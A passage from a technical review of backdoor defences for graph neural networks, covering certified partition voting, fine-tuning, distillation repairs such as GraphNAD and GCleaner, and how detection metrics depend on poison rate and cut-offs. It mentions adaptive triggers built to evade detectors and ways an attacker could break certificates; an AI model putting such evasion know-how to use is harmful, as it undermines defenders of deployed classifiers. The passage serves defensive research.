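Random samples overlap, so one trigger can affect many votes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses*, avoid this by dividing the graph into 30 parts that share no edges or node features. A hash function, which turns a name into a fixed but unpredictable number, assigns each node's features and each edge to one part. The model classifies every part, and the most common label becomes the prediction. They tested the defence on a model that many participants train together, but it works with any trained graph classifier.

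Each changed edge or node can alter only one vote. If the winning label has a votes and the runner-up has b, the result can withstand at least

(a − b − 1) / 2

changes, rounded down. A unanimous vote among 30 parts therefore withstands 14, enough for a five-node trigger that changes only edges, since it has at most ten. The guarantee involves no sampling, so it holds with certainty instead of 99.9% confidence.

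The undefended model's accuracy on the Bitcoin data was 73%. The defence could guarantee the correct label there against any 13 changes for 44% of clean graphs, or 58% with 50 parts. With the defence, no backdoored graph in the tests received the target label, and the vote gave at least 92% of these graphs their correct label on every data set.

The guarantees were much weaker on MUTAG and PROTEINS. An average MUTAG compound has 20 bonds, so many of the 30 parts contain no bonds and give the model little basis for a vote. Further training on divided graphs helped on collections of sparse graphs but lowered certified accuracy on dense ones. The proof also requires the trigger to leave the nodes' numbers unchanged. Atoms in a molecule have no natural numbering, so an attacker who submits the file could renumber them and change every part at once. The defender would have to assign the numbers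 by a rule that a small trigger couldn't disrupt.

All these votes can reduce accuracy across all clean graphs, whereas edge deletion affects only the flagged ones. A defender could combine the two approaches by holding a vote only on graphs that the detector flags. This would confine the loss to flagged graphs without requiring the defender to find the trigger's exact edges. However, any backdoored graph that the detector missed would be classified without a vote, so the certificate would no longer protect every graph.

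## Repairing the model with the same clean graphs

A detector doesn't change the classifier's weights, so the backdoor stays in the model however many triggers the detector catches. Retraining on filtered data can plant the backdoor again if the filter misses some poisoned graphs. *No Matter What You Do* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports a rare measurement of this in an appendix, apparently for the AIDS dataset. Four attacks still succeeded 17% to 52% of the time after filtering with what seems to be Jiang and Li's detector, and 9% to 32% of the time after filtering with XGBD.

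The same thing happens in node classification. Yang, Tang and colleagues removed the triggers that PRAETORIAN had located in three networks and retrained the model, but the attacks still succeeded 62% to 70% of the time. When they also trained the model not to give the located triggers and their victims the target label, the success rates fell below 1%.

A defender cannot retrain the model if someone else trained it and kept the data. The defender has only the weights and a few trusted graphs, but can use those graphs to change the weights.

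### Plain fine-tuning and distillation

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which continues training the model on clean graphs with their correct labels. In distillation, the defender first fine-tunes a copy of the model, called the teacher, and then trains the backdoored original, called the student, to imitate the teacher.

In *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried both on PROTEINS against the GTA attack. They used a graph convolutional network (GCN); a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour; and a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up the neighbours' vectors and passes the sum through a small neural network. Before the repair, the average attack success rate was 94% and clean accuracy was 74%.

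| Network | Clean data | Attack success, fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Attack success, distillation | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 5% | 84% | 72% | 72% | 68% |
| GCN | 20% | 63% | 74% | 59% | 72% |
| GAT | 5% | 86% | 69% | 79% | 68% |
| GAT | 20% | 39% | 72% | 23% | 74% |
| GIN | 5% | 42% | 60% | 41% | 63% |
| GIN | 20% | 23% | 70% | 21% | 69% |

Zhang, Sun and colleagues conclude that bringing the attack's success rate below 25% takes 20% clean data with fine-tuning and 15% with distillation, but only the GIN results fit both figures. For the GCN, the attack succeeded more often after distillation with 20% clean data (59%) than with 15% (48%), so even gaps of ten points may be noise. In PROTEINS, 20% is about 223 graphs, far more than a defender needs to set a cut-off.

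Fine-tuning on clean graphs is a weak repair because those graphs don't contain the trigger. The loss never includes the model's errors on graphs with the trigger, and the parts of the network that respond to the trigger are barely active on clean graphs, so training changes them little.

Lin, Li and Wang also tested fine-tuning, as a baseline for MADE. Their results cover graph classification under GTA and node classification under UGBA, an attack that selects which nodes to poison and generates inconspicuous triggers for them. These are averages over three types of network:

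| Task | Data set | Attack success before | After | Clean accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | AIDS | 99.9% | 90.4% | 96.4% | 94.6% |
| Graphs | PROTEINS | 100% | 91.5% | 68.4% | 73.2% |
| Graphs | ENZYMES | 100% | 32.1% | 35.6% | 28.5% |
| Nodes | Cora | 90.3% | 77.0% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| Nodes | PubMed | 82.6% | 68.8% | 81.7% | 78.7% |
| Nodes | OGB-arxiv | 64.8% | 50.5% | 62.1% | 49.3% |
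| Nodes | Flickr | 85.3% | 37.5% | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Fine-tuning weakened the attack most on ENZYMES and Flickr, where accuracy also fell by 7 and 15 points, respectively. Fine-tuning may have erased much of what those models had learned, including the backdoor.

### How GraphNAD works

Zhang, Sun and colleagues designed GraphNAD to make better use of a small clean set. It is a form of distillation in which the student learns to match the teacher in where activity is concentrated in each graph and in how node vectors change from layer to layer.

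The defender first fine-tunes the teacher for ten passes through the clean graphs and then freezes it. For every clean graph, GraphNAD computes an attention value for each node v at each layer:

attention(v) = (degree of v / highest degree in the graph) × Σᵢ |Fᵢ(v)|ᵖ

Here Fᵢ(v) is the i-th number in the node's vector, and p is 2 by default. For example, if a node has the vector (3, −4) and two edges, and the best-connected node in its graph has four edges, its attention is 2/4 × (9 + 16) = 12.5. A larger p makes active nodes stand out more. If two nodes have equal degrees and one's numbers are three times as large as the other's, it gets three times the attention with p = 1, nine times with p = 2 and 81 times with p = 4.

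GraphNAD then divides the list of attention values by its length as a vector, so that only the distribution over the nodes matters. The alignment loss for a layer is the distance between the two normalised lists:

L_align = ‖a_teacher/‖a_teacher‖ − a_student/‖a_student‖‖

The next part compares layers with each other. For layers i and j, GraphNAD computes

Rⁱʲ = (Fⁱ − Fʲ) / ‖Fⁱ − Fʲ‖

which describes the direction in which the node vectors change between the two layers. It compares the teacher's and the student's values with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of points must move to match another. This is expensive to compute in many dimensions, so GraphNAD projects the points onto lines, where sorting both sets and comparing them in order is enough. By default it uses every pair of layers, which means three pairs in a three-layer network.

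The student's full loss is

Loss = cross-entropy + β × Σ L_align + γ × L_relation

with β and γ both set to 1. The cross-entropy term is the ordinary classification loss on the true labels, and keeps the student accurate. Training lasts 30 passes. With 33 graphs and batches of up to 64, each pass is a single update, so the student changes only 30 times.

It isn't obvious why this works so well. A teacher fine-tuned on so few graphs probably still has much of the backdoor, and the student isn't trained on any triggers either. Zhang, Sun and colleagues argue that attention values magnify the small differences between the backdoored model and the fine-tuned one, which makes the dormant backdoor easier to correct. That would explain how the student matches its teacher, but not how it ends up with less of the backdoor. Perhaps the extra losses disturb the weights behind the trigger more than ordinary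 fine-tuning does. Without a clear explanation, the case for GraphNAD depends on its test results.

### Results with 3% clean data

The main tests cover only graph classification, using a GIN and three attacks (random subgraph, GTA and motif). The Fingerprint dataset contains fingerprints converted to graphs, in four classes.

| Data set | Clean graphs (3%) | Attack success before | After | Change in clean accuracy |
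|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 33 | 43% to 96% | 1.5% | −3.7 to +2.9 points |
| COLLAB | 150 | 77% to 92% | 0.5% to 0.7% | −5.7 to −2.9 points |
| AIDS | 60 | 78% to 100% | 0.6% | −0.7 to +0.7 points |
| Fingerprint | 50 | 92% to 100% | 0.8% to 3.5% | −1.8 to −1.3 points |

Zhang, Sun and colleagues say the attack success rate is below 5% and the accuracy loss is at most 5 points, which is true except for the motif attack on COLLAB. The success rate stayed below 7% with three other types of network. With only 1% clean data, or about 11 graphs for PROTEINS, the rate stayed below 10%.

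The tests were small. The PROTEINS result of 1.47% matches one success in 68 attempts, and a single test with that outcome is compatible with a true success rate of almost 7%. Even that rate is far below the 42% that remained in a GIN after plain fine-tuning on 5% of the data.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues also repaired AIDS classifiers with compounds from two other collections, NCI1 and NCI109. They report attack success rates below 10%, but the random-subgraph attack still succeeded 18% of the time after repair with NCI1. In the other five tests, attacks succeeded 0% to 8% of the time, while accuracy fell to between 81% and 91%, compared with 97% to 99% after repair with AIDS compounds. Giving every compound the more common label would achieve 80% accuracy. The NCI1 labels describe a different property from the AIDS labels, which may explain part of the loss in accuracy.

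**Ablations.** Each loss helps on its own, but the best result needs both:

| Losses added to cross-entropy | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 91.2% |
| Relations between layers | 10.3% | 90.0% |
| Attention alignment | 3.6% | 89.7% |
| Both | 0.6% | 97.5% |

The jump in accuracy in the last row is less certain than it looks. The first three accuracies are consistent with a test set of 340 compounds, but the last is consistent with one of 280, so the last row probably comes from a different run.

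The settings matter less. With p between 1 and 4, the attack success rate was at most 9% on every data set, and with different choices of layer pairs it stayed below 7%. This is useful because a defender can't tune the method on a trigger they don't know.

In the adaptive version of GTA, the attacker knows the defence and adds the alignment loss when training the triggers, so that the backdoored model's attention resembles a clean model's. GraphNAD still reduced the attack's success rate from at least 91% to at most 8%. However, accuracy fell by 10 points on PROTEINS and 12 on COLLAB, a larger drop than the minimal one Zhang, Sun and colleagues describe. This attacker ignores the relation loss, and an attack designed against both losses might do better, since the relation loss alone left a 10% success rate in the ablation.

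### Reconstructing the trigger and unlearning it

Fine-tuning and GraphNAD never show the model a trigger. GCleaner, the method in *No Matter What You Do*, tries to reconstruct one from the backdoored model. It relies on the trigger overriding the rest of the graph, which makes the model give similar outputs for very different graphs that contain it.

The defender trains a small generator to produce a subgraph, including its node features, and inserts it in place of the nodes that GNNExplainer rates as least important. Training continues until the model gives nearly the same output for different clean graphs with the subgraph inserted. In tests, these reconstructed triggers caused the model to assign the target label to 80% to 100% of graphs.

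GCleaner then trains the student with the loss

Loss = ‖S(G′) − S(G)‖² + ‖S(G) − T(G)‖² + λ × (difference between heat maps)

where S and T are the outputs of the student and a fine-tuned teacher, G is a clean graph and G′ is the same graph with the reconstructed trigger. The first term teaches the student that the trigger should make no difference, which is the signal that fine-tuning lacks. The second preserves accuracy on clean graphs. The third compares which nodes matter to the student at each layer with and without the trigger.

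With 3% clean data, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues reduced the success rates of four attacks on four collections of graphs to at most 7%, with an accuracy loss of at most 2.7 points. The results depended on the position and size of the reconstructed trigger. When the generator inserted it at random nodes, the unlearned model still gave the target label to 15% to 31% of trigger-carrying AIDS compounds, perhaps because the generator had found another pattern that changes predictions. A one-node reconstruction left a success rate of 23%, while the largest reconstruction lowered accuracy to 81%.

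GraphNAD's figures are slightly better on AIDS, but results from the two papers, which share several authors, can't be compared that finely. Both papers use anti-backdoor learning as a baseline defense against GTA on AIDS, and the attack's success rate after this defense is 55% in one paper and 10% in the other.

Most later work on repairing graph classifiers concerns federated learning. *MULTIKD*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, uses every client's model as a teacher, including any malicious ones, assuming that backdoored models behave normally on the server's clean graphs. The server repeats the repair in each round. Attack success rates on four collections fell from between 24% and 99% to between 0.1% and 8.6%. *Fend for Yourself!*, by Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026), also repairs federated graph models. *Defending Graph Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks via Symmetry-Aware Graph Self-Distillation*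 (2025) describes a repair for a single model, in which the model's shallow layers guide its deeper ones.

### What a low attack success rate can hide

An attack success rate of 1.5% on PROTEINS is surprisingly low for a model that misclassifies 27% of clean graphs, since ordinary mistakes can also count as successes. In the GraphProt tests, a GCN with no backdoor had a rate of 21% on the same dataset. The two studies may count attacks differently, but the repair may also have made the model less likely to predict the target label.

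That reluctance would cause many errors on the target class, which makes up 40% of PROTEINS. If the repaired model classified 98.5% of the other class and 72.6% of all graphs correctly, it would recognise only about 34% of the target class. Zhang, Sun and colleagues report somewhat lower accuracy for target classes, and say that matching the relations between layers reduces the drop.

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, found large losses of this kind in image models. In one example with 100 classes, a repair cut the attack success rate to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points, yet one class lost 24 to 26 points. The change in overall accuracy is a weighted average,

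change in overall accuracy = Σ (share of class c) × (change in accuracy for class c)

so a loss in one small class almost disappears, and gains elsewhere can cancel a larger one. With only two classes, cancellation is the main danger. On PROTEINS, a 25-point loss in the target class and a 17-point gain in the other would leave overall accuracy unchanged.

Repair with the clean set can damage some classes more than others. A 3% sample of Fingerprint contains only about three graphs of the rarest class, so there is very little data for preserving what the model learned about that class.

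A backdoor may also return after a model is repaired. Song and colleagues cite work in which repaired models with low attack success rates quickly recovered the backdoor, and other work in which attackers reactivated dormant backdoors. Neither GraphNAD's tests nor GCleaner's cover whether the backdoor returns, so a defender who later trains a repaired classifier on outside data should check it for a backdoor again.

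### Using one clean set for the cut-off and the repair

GraphNAD uses 33 PROTEINS graphs, which is within the 20 to 50 that Downer and colleagues use to set their cut-offs. A defender with enough graphs to set the cut-offs therefore has roughly enough to repair the model, and vice versa. Whether the same graphs can serve both purposes depends on which model the defender uses for screening.

The defender can use the same clean graphs to set the cut-off and repair the model by repairing a copy and keeping the original. The defender then has to run both models, using the original to screen incoming graphs, with a cut-off set on all the clean graphs, and the repaired copy to label them. The false alarm guarantee still holds because the original was never trained on the clean graphs. The original is also the better detector, because graphs with triggers should score much like clean ones on a well-repaired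 model.

A defender who keeps only the repaired model needs a new cut-off, because the repair changes the scores. Setting it on the graphs used for the repair would bias it. Fine-tuning raises the model's probability for the labels of those graphs, and GraphNAD also adjusts the internal vectors on them, so they are no longer exchangeable with new clean graphs. Suppose the repaired model's confidence in the explanatory subgraph reaches 0.99 for graphs used in the repair but only 0.93 for new clean ones. A surviving trigger that produces a confidence of 0.96 would stand out among new graphs but fall below a cut-off of 0.99. Thirty updates may be too few for the model to memorise much, but nobody appears to have measured the bias.

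Splitting the set avoids the bias. With 50 clean graphs, the defender could use 33 for the repair and 17 for the cut-off. Under the maximum rule, this raises the expected false alarm rate from 2.0% to 5.6%.

The defender can also divide the 50 graphs into five groups of ten and repair five copies of the model, leaving out a different group each time. Each copy scores the ten graphs left out of its repair, and the defender sets the cut-off from all 50 scores. The defender can then repair the final model with all 50 graphs. The guarantee becomes approximate because the five copies differ slightly from the final model, but the extra computation is small when a repair takes only a few dozen updates.

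The defender also needs unseen graphs to check that the repair hasn't damaged the model. Seventeen are too few, because if the true accuracy is 75%, the measured accuracy will typically be off by about 10 points, which is more than most of the accuracy losses in GraphNAD's tests.

A trigger-carrying graph in the clean set can raise the cut-off whatever its label, but its effect on the repair depends on the label. If the attacker has falsified the label, fine-tuning teaches the model the backdoor again. If the label is true and isn't the target label, fine-tuning teaches the model that the trigger doesn't decide the class, which should help remove the backdoor. With a natural trigger such as Sun and Dai's node type, ordinary clean graphs could therefore help or hinder the repair, depending on which class contains that type more often.

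## How the three goals trade against one another

The result of a defence depends on the detection rate and the false alarm rate, whether the defender refuses flagged graphs, repairs them or removes them from the training data. Loosening the cut-off raises both rates. Jiang and Li judge their defence by the attack success rate and by clean accuracy with the defence in place. Two formulas relate these outcomes to the detection and false alarm rates.

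### What a flag does to accuracy and attack success

Let a be the false alarm rate and d the detection rate. At test time,

Defended clean accuracy = (1 − a) × (accuracy on unflagged clean graphs) + a × (accuracy on flagged clean graphs)

Defended attack success = (1 − d) × (success on missed triggers) + d × (success on flagged triggers)

The last term in each formula depends on what the defender does after flagging a graph. Both terms are zero if the defender refuses to classify the graph and a refusal counts as a wrong answer, but a repair can leave them above zero.

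Take an imaginary classifier that labels 90% of clean graphs correctly and gives the target label to 77% of graphs with a trigger. A loose cut-off catches 80% of triggers and flags 20% of clean graphs, and a strict one catches 40% and flags 2%. Suppose a repair gives the correct label to 30% of the flagged clean graphs but leaves 10% of the flagged triggers working. If the classifier does equally well on flagged and unflagged graphs before the response, the results are:

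| Response | Loose: clean accuracy | Loose: attack success | Strict: clean accuracy | Strict: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 72% | 15% | 88% | 46% |
| Repair | 78% | 23% | 89% | 50% |
| Send to a person who is right 95% of the time | 91% | 15% | 90% | 46% |

Repair scores higher than refusal on clean accuracy, but with the loose cut-off it gives a wrong label to 14% of all clean graphs without any warning, whereas the user knows from a refusal that something may be wrong. Jiang and Li's formula for defence accuracy counts each label as right or wrong and does not cover refusals. A paper that left refused graphs out of the calculation would report 90% for both cut-offs, even though one refuses ten times as many clean graphs as the other.

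In practice, the graphs a detector flags usually differ from those it misses, so the detection rate alone doesn't determine how much the attack success rate falls. Suppose that out of 100 graphs with a trigger, the attack works on 77 and the detector flags 80. Refusing the flagged graphs lowers the attack success rate to zero if the attack fails on all 20 missed graphs, but only to 20% if it works on all of them.

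Working backward from a repair's result to the detection rate is just as imprecise. On MUTAG, the drop from 77% to 5% after Jiang and Li's repair is compatible with any detection rate from 72% to 100%.

### The same two cut-offs at two poison rates

When a defender discards flagged training graphs and retrains, the model itself changes, so the formulas above no longer apply. The defender then needs to know how many clean graphs the screening removes and how many poisoned ones remain. If π is the poison rate before screening,

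New poison rate = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − a)]

Here are the loose and strict cut-offs applied to 1,000 training graphs:

| | 5% poisoned, loose | 5% poisoned, strict | 50% poisoned, loose | 50% poisoned, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs flagged | 230 | 39 | 500 | 210 |
| Poisoned graphs among them | 40 | 20 | 400 | 200 |
| Precision | 17% | 51% | 80% | 95% |
| F1 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
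| Clean graphs lost | 190 | 19 | 100 | 10 |
| Poisoned graphs left | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| New poison rate | 1.3% | 3.1% | 20% | 38% |

F1 favours the strict cut-off when 5% of the graphs are poisoned and the loose one when half are, although the detector is the same. In terms of the two rates,

F1 = 2πd / [π(1 + d) + (1 − π)a]

When triggers are rare, 1 − π is close to 1 and false alarms dominate the denominator, but missed triggers matter more as triggers become common. The two cut-offs have equal F1 scores at a poison rate of 13.8%. An experimenter who poisoned 10% of the graphs would prefer the strict cut-off (F1 of 0.51 against 0.44), and one who poisoned 20% would prefer the loose one (0.62 against 0.54).

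A higher F1 also doesn't mean a weaker backdoor. With 5% of the graphs poisoned, the strict cut-off has a higher F1 than the loose one but leaves three times as many poisoned graphs in the training data. Even the ten that the loose cut-off leaves may be enough for the backdoor to work, since Sun and Dai's attack succeeded at least 72% of the time with 1% of the training graphs poisoned.

### What accuracy can hide

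Plain accuracy depends on the mix of graphs too:

Accuracy = 1 − π(1 − d) − (1 − π)a

A detector that flags nothing has an accuracy of 1 − π, or 0.90 at the 10% poison rate in the main tests by Guan and colleagues. Another detector is more accurate only if more than half of the graphs it flags carry a trigger.

The formula implies that XGBD, at its best accuracy of 0.98, caught at least 80% of the triggers and flagged at most 2.2% of the clean graphs. An accuracy of 0.92 is much less informative, because the detection rate could be as low as 20% or the false alarm rate as high as 8.9%. XGBD had this accuracy on MUTAG against the explainer-guided attack, with an AUC of 0.90. In the same set of tests, the explainability score also had this accuracy on ENZYMES with random triggers, but its AUC was only 0.63.

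Guan and colleagues also varied the poison rate and found that XGBD stayed effective. Their AUC results can support this finding because AUC doesn't depend on the proportion of backdoored graphs. Accuracy is harder to compare across poison rates, since a detector that flags nothing scores 0.95 at a 5% poison rate and 0.80 at 20%.

### The mix behind the seven-measure results

Downer, Wang and Wang (2024) write in a table caption in *Securing GNNs*, the first version of their paper on the seven-measure vote, that a good choice for the number of required votes should give a high F1, a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate. The table contains only F1. The later version adds average accuracy, so readers can estimate the missing rates from the two figures.

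The accuracy with all seven votes required, when the detector flags almost nothing, again reveals the mix of graphs. The table covers all six attacks and allows for the few triggers the detector still catches:

| Attack | Accuracy, seven votes | Inferred share with triggers | F1 for flagging everything | Best average F1 of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.53 | 47% | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Clean-label | 0.13 | 87% | 0.93 | 0.86 |
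| Motif | 0.42 | 58% | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| TRAP | 0.44 | 59% | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Low-importance nodes | 0.52 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Designed against the detector | 0.55 | 45% | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The vote beats flagging everything by about 0.17 for random triggers but only by about 0.05 for motifs and TRAP. For clean-label attacks, the vote matches flagging everything, at 0.93, only when the defender lowers the cut-offs to the median clean value.

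These shares are an inference, and they conflict with the stated poison rate of 20%, at which flagging nothing would give an accuracy of 0.80. But two other results support the inference. For random triggers with one vote required, Downer and colleagues report an F1 of 0.73 and an accuracy of 0.67. If only 20% of the graphs carried triggers, a detector with that F1 would have an accuracy of at least 0.85. Both reported figures are averages over many runs, which makes the calculation inexact, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of at least 18 points.

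The other evidence is an example from the first version, in which the attacker put triggers in 20% of the MUTAG training data. The plot covers 30 clean training graphs and 14 with triggers, so 32% of them carried a trigger. Downer and colleagues may have tested only some of the clean training graphs, perhaps because running an explainer on every graph is slow. They don't explain the difference, and nothing in the paper accounts for a share as high as 87%.

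### What the vote would do at lower poison rates

For a single run, F1 and accuracy together determine what share of all the graphs the detector correctly flagged:

Correctly flagged share = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / [2 × (1 − F1)]

Dividing this by the share of graphs with triggers gives the detection rate, and the remaining errors give the false alarm rate. For random triggers, with two votes required, F1 is 0.81 and accuracy is 0.80. The correctly flagged share is then 42% of all graphs, or about 91% of those with triggers. The table applies this to each setting and then recalculates F1 for lower poison rates:

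| Votes required | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Reported F1 | F1 at 20% poisoned | F1 at 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 59% | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 91% | 29% | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 75% | 13% | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 52% | 5% | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 19% | 2% | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The rates are approximate because they come from rounded averages. Elsewhere, the paper implies an F1 slightly below 0.80 with two votes required, which would lower the rates in that row to about 83% detection and 23% false alarms. Either way, requiring two votes gives the best F1 on the mix that Downer and colleagues seem to have tested, but three votes would be better at a poison rate of 20% and four at 5%. With two votes and a 5% poison rate, only about one flagged graph in seven would carry a trigger.

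This also changes how to interpret the small drop in F1 when Downer and colleagues halved the poison rate to 10%. If the tested graphs had reflected the two poison rates, F1 should have dropped more, from 0.59 to 0.40 with two votes and the estimated detection and false alarm rates. The experiment is therefore good evidence that poisoned graphs still have unusual measurements when the model is trained on fewer of them, but weak evidence that a defender can find rare triggers without many false alarms.

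The mix of clean and backdoored graphs also affects comparisons between attacks. Downer and colleagues call the attack designed against their detector the strongest threat to it, and its best average F1 is lower than TRAP's. But TRAP has the lower accuracy, which they suggest may be due to more false alarms. The same calculation supports their explanation. With two votes required, the estimated false alarm rate is about 45% for TRAP and 29% for the other attack, while the detection rates are 86% and 81%. If half of the graphs in both tests carried triggers, F1 would be about 0.74 for TRAP and 0.77 for the other attack, so TRAP would be slightly harder to detect.

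For clean-label attacks, when one vote is enough to flag a graph, the estimates are too sensitive to rounding to be much use. The detection rate is between 81% and 88%, and the false alarm rate is between 53% and 100%. When three votes are required, the detector catches about a third of the graphs with triggers and flags 12% to 20% of the clean ones. It can evidently tell some graphs with triggers from clean ones, but far less well than one would expect from an F1 of 0.86.

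### Choosing a cut-off

F1 is a poor guide to choosing the cut-off because it builds in its own trade-off between false alarms and missed backdoors. Flagging one more graph that has probability p of carrying a trigger adds, on average, 2p to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if p is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.80, a defender maximizing F1 would stop flagging graphs once their chance of carrying a trigger fell to 40%. That limit depends on how well the detector does on the test set's mix of clean and backdoored graphs, not on how much harm an attack would cause.

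At test time, the defender can replace this with actual costs. If a missed trigger costs M and a false alarm costs F, flagging a graph is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed trigger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the defender should flag any graph with more than a 4.8% probability of containing a trigger. Few detectors give this probability directly, but the defender can apply the same principle by loosening the cut-off as long as each extra trigger caught adds fewer than 20 false alarms.

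For random triggers at a 5% poison rate, the estimates for the seven-measure vote imply these prices:

| Change in votes required | Extra false alarms per extra trigger caught |
|---|---|
| From 5 to 4 | 2 |
| From 4 to 3 | 6 |
| From 3 to 2 | 20 |
| From 2 to 1 | about 100 |

A defender who considers a missed trigger ten times as bad as a false alarm should require three votes. On the mix that Downer and colleagues seem to have used, going from three votes to two adds only about 1.2 false alarms for each extra trigger caught, which is why their recommendation looks as if it has little downside.

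Training data need a different calculation, because the harm doesn't grow in proportion to the number of missed graphs. A few poisoned graphs may do nothing, and a few more may be enough to implant a backdoor that works on every later graph with the trigger. In the example with 1,000 graphs and a 5% poison rate, the loose cut-off removes 171 more clean graphs than the strict one and leaves 10 poisoned graphs instead of 30. The right choice depends on how many the attack needs:

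- If it needs 40, both cut-offs stop it, and the strict one wastes fewer clean graphs.
- If it needs 20, only the loose cut-off stops it. This is worthwhile if a live backdoor would cost more than losing 171 clean graphs.
- If it needs five, neither cut-off stops it. The extra false alarms then achieve nothing, and the defender would do better to use the strict cut-off and repair the model afterwards.

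The defender doesn't know this number, but can estimate it by planting their own triggers in a copy of the data and retraining with different numbers of poisoned graphs. The defender can also estimate how much accuracy drops when clean graphs are lost, by removing some at random, retraining, and testing on trusted graphs. This may underestimate the drop, since real false alarms can fall mostly on one class.

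An attack may also never have happened. On 1,000 clean graphs, the loose cut-off would remove 200 and the strict one 20. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has poisoned 5% of the data with an attack that needs 20 graphs. The loose cut-off is then worthwhile only if a working backdoor would do more harm than losing about 1,800 clean graphs, compared with 171 if the attack were certain. That might be true for a company that checks payments for fraud, but probably not for a laboratory that screens compounds and retests all those it selects.

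The share of graphs the detector flags gives some information about the poison rate. Since no detector can catch more than all the triggers,

Poison rate ≥ (share flagged − a) / (1 − a)

The strict cut-off flags 3.9% of the graphs when the true poison rate is 5%, which gives a lower limit of 1.9% on the poison rate. But the defender knows the false-positive rate, a, only approximately. When the cut-off is the highest of 50 clean scores, a could plausibly be as high as 5.8%, so flagging 3.9% of the graphs wouldn't prove that an attack had taken place. An upper limit on the poison rate has to come from outside the detector. For example, if untrusted contributors supplied 8% of the graphs, the poison rate can't exceed 8%.

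### What a paper has to report

A reader can make these calculations if a paper reports four counts for each attack, data set and setting: triggers caught, triggers missed, clean graphs flagged and clean graphs passed. From these counts, the reader can work out the detection and false alarm rates and apply them to any poison rate, which an average F1 doesn't allow. Downer and colleagues describe computing these counts for every detection attempt, so they could have published them without running new experiments.

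The counts are more useful when reported at several cut-offs, especially strict ones. If 5% of graphs are poisoned, a detector with a 29% false alarm rate flags about 275 clean graphs in every thousand graphs screened, so a defender may care more about its detection rate at a 1% or 2% false alarm rate than about its best F1. AUC doesn't show that detection rate, because it gives equal weight to parts of the curve with too many false alarms to be usable.

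A paper on a defence that refuses or repairs graphs also needs to report the accuracy on flagged clean graphs, the attack success rate on missed triggers and the number of refusals. A paper on a defence that discards training graphs needs to report the clean accuracy and attack success rate after retraining, alongside those of a model trained only on trigger-free graphs.

Tests on unpoisoned data are important too, because a defender usually doesn't know whether an attack has taken place. *LoSplit* (Jin and Zhang, 2025) reports such a test for a defence that classifies nodes within one graph. The false alarm rate was close to zero, and accuracy was almost the same as without the defence. F1 can't distinguish a low false alarm rate from a high one here, because when there are no triggers to find, it is zero whether there is one false alarm or a thousand.
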